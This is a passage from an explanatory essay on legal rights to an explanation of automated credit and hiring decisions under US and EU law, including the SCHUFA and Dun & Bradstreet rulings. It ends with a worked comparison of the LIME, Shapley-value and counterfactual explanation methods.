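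Even with a stable model, the reason given for a refusal can mislead an applicant if a higher value of some factor does not always improve her chances. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. "Length of employment" would then be an accurate reason, but it would not tell an applicant whether she had stayed too long or not long enough. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that would get her a loan at a high rate may be quite different from those that would get her a low rate.

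Most of this criticism concerns recourse, but a principal reason can explain a decision well even when it is poor advice. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge this, and connect principal reasons with procedural justice, the idea that a person deserves to know which factors dominated a decision about her. A lender that mentioned only the easiest improvement could conceal that the decision had depended largely on something like race, and leave her believing that she could have controlled the outcome. For a law against discrimination, this is a strong argument in favour of the American approach. It also makes it hard to defend letting lenders write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long, because that detail would help both applicants who want to improve and those who suspect unfairness.

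The more troubling part of the critique concerns the power lenders have in choosing which reasons to give. Nobody can read a list of every feature in a large model, so the law lets the lender choose which to disclose. A lender could choose reasons that steer an applicant towards the loan most profitable for the lender. To choose well on her behalf, it would need to know about her health, family and plans, and gathering that information to support her autonomy would invade her privacy. It could instead let her test how different changes affect the model's decision, but with enough attempts she or a competitor could reconstruct the model, so few lenders are likely to allow much of this.

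Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their reasons. In the scorecard example, this could take just one more sentence, telling the applicant that the lender had compared her with people who narrowly passed. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to act in the interest of the person receiving the explanation. That would address self-serving reasons more directly, but it is hard to reconcile with the lender's interest in selling her the loan.

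### Mistakes in the credit file

A more modest use of a notice is to alert an applicant that the lender acted on false information. With the two defaults that belonged to another woman of the same name, a letter giving "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason would prompt the applicant to check her credit report, and would also state her right to dispute it.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Congress ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports, and the FTC published its main results in December 2012. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three major credit reporting agencies with a study associate, who encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their score. The FTC had Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, rescore the reports with potential errors.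 After the disputes, the FTC compared each participant's new reports with the old ones.

Of the participants, 26% found at least one potentially material error. Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy* reports that 21% had at least one report modified after the dispute process, and 13% had a change in their credit score as a result. Hunton reports that 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms for loans or insurance. So roughly four in five of those who found a possible error got a report changed, and about one in five had an error that could have cost them money.

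The 26% figure reflects errors that participants believed they had found, and the 21% figure may also include unproven errors, because an agency must delete disputed information that it cannot verify. Still, 5% is a high rate for records that lenders consult about most adults. The FTC noted in later testimony that inaccurate reports can also hurt lenders by leading them to turn away good customers or lend to riskier ones than they intended.

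The study is only indirect evidence of the value of notices. Its participants had not been prompted by a refusal letter to check their reports, and an assistant helped them. It shows that people who check their files with help can often get them changed, but not how many refused applicants check at all. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who received notices and see how many requested their reports, disputed an item and then got credit. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues called for research into what people do with such explanations.

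Notices will probably also miss some errors. The lender lists only the factors with the largest shortfalls, and a mistake may have reduced the applicant's points on a factor that ranked fifth and was left out. If those points would have lifted her over the pass mark, the mistake caused the refusal, but the notice would not show it. The free report protects her better in that case because it contains the whole record, not just what the lender selected from it.

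### Complex models and the law in late 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that Regulation B still applied in full to lenders using machine learning, so a company must give specific and accurate reasons even if it relies on complex algorithms. Lenders had reason to wonder about this because the regulation developed alongside scorecards. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out the position formally. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not tick a reason on the checklist in its sample forms unless it accurately and specifically identifies why they refused someone.

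Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. Russell Vought, then the bureau's acting director, wrote in the notice that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

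The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars had interpreted a duty that already existed. In August 2026 the CFPB commentary still required reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender considered or scored, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that ticks "income insufficient" when its model's result depended on something else does not comply with the commentary. Applicants can also sue under the Act themselves. But the regulator is no longer publicly committed to reading the rules this way, so a lender that tests how vague a reason can be faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2023.

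Some states are extending similar duties beyond credit. In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law covers "consequential decisions" about lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, but exempts some insurers and health-care organisations that other rules govern. It applies whenever the output of a system that processes personal data plays more than a trivial part in the decision and affects the outcome.

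Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must provide a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. Under the statute, however, the bank must tell customers how to request and correct their personal data, and they have to follow those instructions to do so. They have no right to have a prediction or score corrected.

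The Colorado statute also lets a refused applicant ask for human review, which federal credit law does not. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The 2024 act would have required the organisation to give the applicant the principal reasons for the decision, but the current statute does not expressly do so. It does require that the reviewer, who works for the organisation, have access to the principal factors behind the output. A Colorado borrower will have both federal and state rights, because the lender must still send the federal notice. That notice can satisfy both laws if it also includes what the state requires. A job applicant in Behm's position would learn that software had played a part in his rejection and could ask a person to look again, but only "to the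 extent commercially reasonable", which a large chain may well interpret narrowly.

California's new rules start on the same day. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, they apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so a bank can avoid them by giving a properly informed employee real authority over the result. Where the rules apply, a person can find out how the system processed her information to produce its output, which is closer to an explanation than anything Colorado's statute guarantees. With some exceptions, the business must also let her either opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a human.

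How much Colorado's law achieves will depend on the state's attorney general, who must adopt detailed rules by 1 January and is the only person who can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general's department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months' grace. Consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for stronger rules. The legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the law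 in its first budget year, assuming it would need an additional four-tenths of a full-time employee.

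## The European right to an explanation

Federal law expressly requires American lenders to give reasons. Scholars at first disagreed about whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained an equivalent right. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that uses personal data, including phone companies, landlords and employers as well as banks, so a European in Kyle Behm's position could at least try to rely on it.

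### Four articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a ban that applies whether or not she objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A decision-maker that relies on the contract or her consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

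Article 13 requires an organisation to inform a person when it collects data from her, and Article 14 when it obtains data about her elsewhere, even if she does not ask. Under Article 15 she can ask at any time what data the organisation holds on her and how it uses the data. If the organisation makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, all three articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her.

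None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, does. It lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the proper safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer weighs an application herself and treats a score as one consideration among several, the article does not apply, and these provisions do not require the bank to explain the logic of the score. If she signs whatever the software recommends, the decision still counts as solely automated, because under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. This limit is sensible for a ban on decisions made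 without people but odd as a condition for explanations, since an applicant whom an officer turned down because of a doubtful score has just as much reason to want one.

### The dispute of 2017

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. Only the first is possible before the decision has been made. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to disclose "the logic involved" when they obtain the data, which is usually before they decide anything, so they argued that the phrase can only mean how the system works in general. They read Article 15 the same way, even though a person may ask for the information after a decision, because it uses the same words and "envisaged consequences" suggests the future.

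The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. Wachter and colleagues also took this as evidence that the omission was deliberate. In their view, the GDPR gave people a limited "right to be informed", and they wanted legislators to add a right to explanation.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person asking, who usually has no technical training, and must at least help her use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general explanations of a model can be separated from explanations of particular decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a complete account of the model and the person's data are enough to work out her result.

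That last argument is right about the loan formula worked out by hand earlier, but it is weaker for large models, because no company would hand over a complete account of one and few applicants could use it. The argument from purpose is much stronger. An applicant who learns only that the bank considers "income, employment and payment history" has a right to contest her refusal but doesn't know what to contest. The drafting history is the strongest argument against a right to explanation, because a court that finds the right in the words "meaningful information" restores something the negotiators had removed.

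### When a credit score is the decision

The CJEU first had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, collects financial data on individuals and sells scores to banks, shops and phone companies. A German regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), described the bureau's base score as the probability that a person will meet her payment obligations. More exactly, it is the rate at which a group of people like her meets theirs. SCHUFA then adjusts the score for the customer's industry. In a lecture on credit scoring, Blasek (2025) gave the example of a person with a base score of 99.62% who scored 9,955 for banks and 9,988 for online and mail-order shops.

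The woman who brought the case had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score and got a general description of the method. She then complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who refused to act. According to the Saarland chamber of commerce, IHK Saarland, the commissioner thought SCHUFA had told her as much about the calculation as the law required. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the CJEU.

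SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. If that were correct, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and it would not have to explain its logic. The applicant might still be entitled to an explanation from the bank, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by applying Article 22 to the score itself. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, and the score significantly affects a person if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. When these conditions are met, the bureau has made an automated decision, and the applicant can ask it for meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

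The ruling put the duty to explain on the company that knew how the score was produced. But the applicant now had to show how strongly the bank had relied on the score, and the bank usually holds that evidence.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The question of 2017 came before the CJEU in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of its judgment, an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, saying that her credit standing was insufficient. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog article on the judgment, notes that the refusal puzzled the customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because her credit score was good.

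CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute moved on to the courts. An Austrian court held, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. CK still had no explanation when she tried to have the decision enforced. The enforcing court did not know exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to do, so it asked the CJEU.

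The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", which has somewhat different senses in the GDPR's language versions (the French text, for example, has "utiles", or useful). The court treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible. It then considered the neighbouring provisions, which require organisations to communicate in concise and plain language. Finally, it reasoned that the purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22, which they cannot do effectively without an explanation. The judges thus found the right to explanation in Article 15, for much the same reason that Selbst and Powles had given eight years earlier.

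The decision-maker must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of her data the procedure used and how. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the process that produced the result. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not comply, nor would a reason that played no part in her result.

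Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy this duty by sending CK its algorithm. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to be an explanation. A company could send a customer 40 pages of equations, disclosing its whole method, without helping her understand the decision. This objection to complexity does not apply to a simple formula. The applicant who scored 0.88 under the hand-worked loan formula would learn more from its three numbers than from most letters explaining a decision.

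The court suggested that it would be better to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not use the term. The blog article presents this information as part of what the company must provide, but the court's summary says only that it "could in particular be appropriate". A company may therefore choose another form of explanation if it is equally clear.

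### Who weighs a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the logic of its assessments was a trade secret. Credit bureaus had good reason to expect this argument to succeed, because in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring method secret under the country's older data protection law. According to Blasek, the ruling protected the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the way SCHUFA formed comparison groups, which is nearly everything an applicant would want to know.

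The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. Because data protection is not an absolute right, the person may still see only part of the information, but the balancing must not end in a refusal to tell them anything.

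*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* welcomes this as a first step but points out that consumers still cannot get contested information directly. This matters because a judge who can assess whether disclosing a bureau's weightings would help a competitor may still not notice that the bureau has confused the applicant with her sister. The applicant would notice, but she has not seen the papers. The procedure also takes time and money, which few people will spend on a phone contract of €10 a month.

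### SCHUFA wins four appeals

German courts had to apply both rulings but were generally reluctant to. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused the civil courts of continuing "business as usual" and finding new arguments for their old positions. The title refers to a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the principle that rights under EU law must be effective in practice.

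The burden of proof illustrates Janal's point. In June 2025 the appeal court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025) repeated the CJEU's test and added that it was not enough to show that the score might have influenced the other company. That is unobjectionable as a statement of the law, but an applicant outside the bank can seldom show more. Two months earlier, the regional court in Bayreuth had been more generous, presuming that a score a company had paid for was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise.

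The Federal Court of Justice settled the point on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases, led by I ZR 227/25. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the facts of the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. His base score was 20.22%. The letter also gave his probability of meeting his obligations for each enquiry. For enquiries from a single bank, this probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference.

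The table also graded him on several types of data, with grades from a double plus to a minus. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, lists the types from the judgments: general data such as date of birth and gender, past payment defaults, recent credit activity, use of credit, length of credit history and, in some cases, address data. Even with this much disclosed, the man could not tell why he had scored 20.

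The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an account of the calculation. The appeal court in Dresden partly reversed this in October 2025. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced the score and to explain how informative the score was, but did not require it to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set the order aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

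SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the man. The federal judges agreed that calculating a score is an automated decision, but held that it affects a person significantly only if another company relies on it decisively in dealing with that person. Otherwise, SCHUFA does not have to explain the calculation. The base score may therefore fall outside the right to an explanation. SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only for the person's own information and never passes it on, and the Dresden court must now determine whether that is true.

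On the burden of proof, however, the court sided with applicants. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision about a contract soon afterwards. The court will then presume that the decision was largely due to the score unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Evidence that the bank had rejected the applicant over a missing payslip might do so. The judges named six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg, that had required more from claimants. SCHUFA's side had pointed out that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness independently. The court answered that this duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

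Once the presumption holds, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each grade and how it weights the types of data against one another. It must also explain obvious anomalies, such as scores that differ widely for no visible reason. The 2023 letter would not have been enough. SCHUFA cannot refuse with a general claim of trade secrecy, because a court or authority has to weigh that claim. In line with the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, SCHUFA does not have to disclose the formula or every step of the calculation.

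The court also told the claimants to redraft two of their requests. One was for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", which the court found too indefinite to enforce. American lenders have used almost the same idea, called principal reasons, for fifty years. The scorecard example supports the German judges' objection, since the main reason there depended on the comparison group. A request for the weight of every type of data avoids that difficulty but makes the letter longer.

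The other request was about how informative the score was, and vagueness was not its only problem. Pfitzer reports that, in the court's view, the GDPR does not entitle people to information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model. A man with a score of 20.22% can therefore learn what lowered it, but not whether about one in five people with that score actually pay their debts. The European right covers explanations of a score, but largely excludes the information needed to judge whether the score should be used at all.

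### What the judgments leave out

SCHUFA celebrated the rulings as a victory, and most commentators paid them little attention because they concerned an old scoring model that it was already replacing. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, thinks both reactions are mistaken. The title means "transparency only when it hurts". Hubrig approves of the presumption and compares it to lightning and thunder: if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows at once, nobody should have to prove the connection from the bank's internal papers. (It is slightly too strong to say, as Hubrig does, that the burden of proof is reversed. SCHUFA has to shake the presumption, which is easier than proving the opposite.)

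Hubrig objects that people can find out how SCHUFA weights their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that citizens in a democracy should be able to examine the systems that govern their lives before those systems exclude them. The court has turned a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage by tying the explanation to a concrete disadvantage.

There is a good case for giving people this information before they are refused. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation rests partly on the ability to plan, and a person who wants to rent a flat next spring could use the information now. But the restriction comes from the regulation itself. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic in cases covered by Article 22, which covers only decisions with significant effects. The phrase "at least in those cases" in Article 15 might have supported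 a wider reading, but it reads more naturally as permission to disclose more than as a duty to do so. People still have a general right to see the data a bureau holds on them, whether or not they have been refused. Someone whose file contains another person's defaults can therefore find that out in advance, but not how much those defaults count.

Janal wrote three weeks before the judgments, which support the criticism more strongly than a defeat for SCHUFA would have. The federal court based its presumption on the principle of effectiveness, which Janal had accused the lower courts of neglecting. But none of the four claimants has yet received the explanation. They got their letters from SCHUFA in 2023. In late 2026, they have to return to Dresden, amend their requests and show which companies turned them down and when.

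Germany's new provision on scoring, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, came into force on 20 November 2026. The country's data protection authorities set out their view six days later in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They regard the section as a national exception to the ban in Article 22, so it can permit a score that would otherwise be an unlawful automated decision. It does not permit the underlying use of personal data, which still needs a legal basis in the GDPR. The new section should not reduce the right to an explanation, since the Federal Court of Justice held that the right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

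### Two newer rights

A new EU Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, began to apply to lenders on the same day that section 37a took effect. It tightens the assessment of creditworthiness, restricts the data lenders may use and covers "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). Article 18(8) gives applicants a right to explanation whenever a lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This wording avoids much of the litigation described above, because an applicant need not show that the processing was the sole basis of the decision or that a score was decisive. She can also request an explanation even if she was not refused credit.

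She can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the American notice, this right links the explanation to a review. If the lender refuses her application, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

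The problem that led to the SCHUFA case is likely to recur. The duty to explain falls on the lender, which may not know the logic behind a score it bought from a bureau. The lender could require the bureau by contract to disclose that logic, and the new duty gives it a reason to. Otherwise, the applicant may have to find out from the bank how the score affected her application, and from SCHUFA how her history affected the score.

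The third right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

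| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which another company relies heavily | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful |
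| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, which may be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Under Article 22, if the decision rests on a contract or consent; otherwise under the law that authorises it | Yes, of the assessment and the decision | Not included |
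| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; for credit scoring, in practice December 2027 |

The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of its rules, including those for the listed high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. Credit scoring now counts as a high-risk use only from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so a lawyer might argue that the right already exists. The more natural reading is that the right depends on a system being high-risk, so it won't apply to lending until credit scoring counts as high-risk.

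In the omnibus, the Commission also proposed changing the GDPR to let organisations refuse abusive requests for access to data and more easily justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. *Nicht alles hat Personenbezug* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Loschelder, described the changes to the access right as still under discussion in March. In late November the Datenschutzkonferenz was still applying Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions. The omnibus has delayed the newest of the three rights, but the one courts have spent years interpreting remains in place.

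Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little in consumer lending. It could matter more for someone like Behm. Suppose a European supermarket uses an AI system to rate applicants on their test answers, and a manager reads the ratings before choosing whom to interview. If the manager makes the actual decision, a GDPR claim may fail because the decision was not "solely automated", and the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover job applications. Article 86 would let the applicant ask the supermarket what part the rating played and what else counted. It would not entitle him to learn how the vendor turned his answers into a rating. If the test only added up points that people had fixed in advance, the software might not count as an AI system under the Act.

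## One refused loan explained by three methods

Neither American nor European law prescribes a method for working out why a model refused someone. Three well-known methods for explaining a decision after the fact are LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case; Shapley values, which divide a result among the features; and counterfactual explanations.

The differences between the three methods are easiest to see on a model simple enough to check by eye. Suppose a lender's software approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least €30,000 a year and has no missed payments on record. It outputs 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A woman who earns €28,000 a year and has one missed payment applies, and the software outputs 0.

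### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. It has four steps:

1. Create artificial applicants by changing some of the real applicant's features.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each one a weight that is larger the more it resembles the real applicant.
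4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few features.

The chosen formula g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for an artificial applicant z, and g(z) is the simple formula's output. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D from the real applicant grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as using too many features.

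If σ is so small that only incomes between €27,000 and €29,000 matter, the model refuses every artificial applicant in that range, whatever their payment record. The best-fitting formula is then a constant zero, so both features get a coefficient of zero.

A wider neighbourhood gives a different answer. A simplified example has just four people: the applicant, someone like her with €35,000, someone like her with no missed payments, and someone like her with both advantages. The model approves only the last. If each changed feature multiplies a person's weight by w, the four weights are 1, w, w and w², and the fitted formula gives each advantage a coefficient of w / (1 + w). This is 0.09 if w is 0.1 and 0.5 if all four people count equally. The lender can therefore get any coefficient from almost zero to 0.5 by choosing how wide "local" should be. In real applications, chance also affects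 the coefficients because the artificial cases are a sample, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

LIME can still be very good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on software that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the software relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An engineer who sees this can tell that the software will probably fail on posts from anywhere else.

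Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model may behave so irregularly, even close to the case, that no simple formula is faithful to it. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the artificial cases and reporting the result. That is sensible, but a good fit isn't enough, because in the narrow version of the loan example the formula fits perfectly and is useless to the applicant.

### Shapley values

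In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the idea to divide a model's output among its features and named their version SHAP. The calculation starts from a baseline, which can be a reference person or a whole group. It then replaces the baseline's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order can matter, the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

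φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than feature i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The baseline is an approved borrower with an income of €35,000 and no missed payments. Changing the income to the applicant's lowers the output from 1 (approved) to 0 (refused), and adding her missed payment then changes nothing. If the missed payment is added first, it causes the whole drop, and changing the income then has no effect. Each feature contributes −1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, −½.

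The two values add up to −1, the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also required that a feature absent from a case get zero, and that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

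The Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen what replaces the missing features. If the baseline is a refused borrower with €40,000 and two missed payments, every combination leads to a refusal and both Shapley values are zero. Lundberg and Lee average over a data set instead of using one reference person. If the model approves 60% of the people in the data, the applicant's two features get −0.3 each. American lenders make the same choice when they pick a comparison group for a scorecard.

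### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to the result she wanted. The method searches for an alternative set of data, x′, that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the real and the alternative data. The lender repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which penalises wrong outputs, until the result is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), and then adding up the results.

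Suppose the typical spread is €8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. The closest combination that would be approved is an income of €30,000 and no missed payments, at a distance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. If λ is below 1.25, the total is lowest when her data stay the same. Above 1.25, the search produces the explanation that she would have got the loan if she had earned €30,000 and missed no payments. If more than half of the lender's applicants had no missed payments, the spread for missed payments would be zero, and the lender would have to adapt the measure to avoid dividing by zero.

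The choice of distance can change the explanation completely. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They calculated what each student would have needed for an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual was a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. With the recommended distance, it was the same grade average and an exam score of 34.9.

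### Three true answers

| Method | Question | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with a narrow neighbourhood | How does the output vary among people very similar to her? | It does not vary, so both coefficients are 0 |
| Shapley values with the approved baseline | How much of the difference between her output and the baseline's belongs to each feature? | −½ to income and −½ to the missed payment |
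| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would have got her the loan? | An income of €30,000 and no missed payments |

All three answers are faithful to the model. They are also more closely related than they look, since Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME yields Shapley values with a particular set of weights. An applicant who receives only one of them can easily take it for the answer to a different question. She might conclude from the zeros that her income was irrelevant, or from the halves that a raise would solve half of her problem, when a raise alone would still leave her without the loan.

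The counterfactual is the most useful of the three to her, but it too is incomplete, because it doesn't show that the missed payment would have led to a refusal even if she had earned €100,000. The Shapley values with the approved baseline would be the same whether she earned €29,900 or €9,000, so they don't show how close she came.

### How often the methods disagree

Data scientists regularly run into such differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all accepted that the methods' raw numbers were not comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One recalled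 a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several models. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for a number of defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of German loan applications with 20 features. However, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of photographs in nearly the same order.

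In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP 67% of the time and one of its rivals only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation or theory, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no solution, and two measured which explanation fitted the model better. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is 12 of 14 people.

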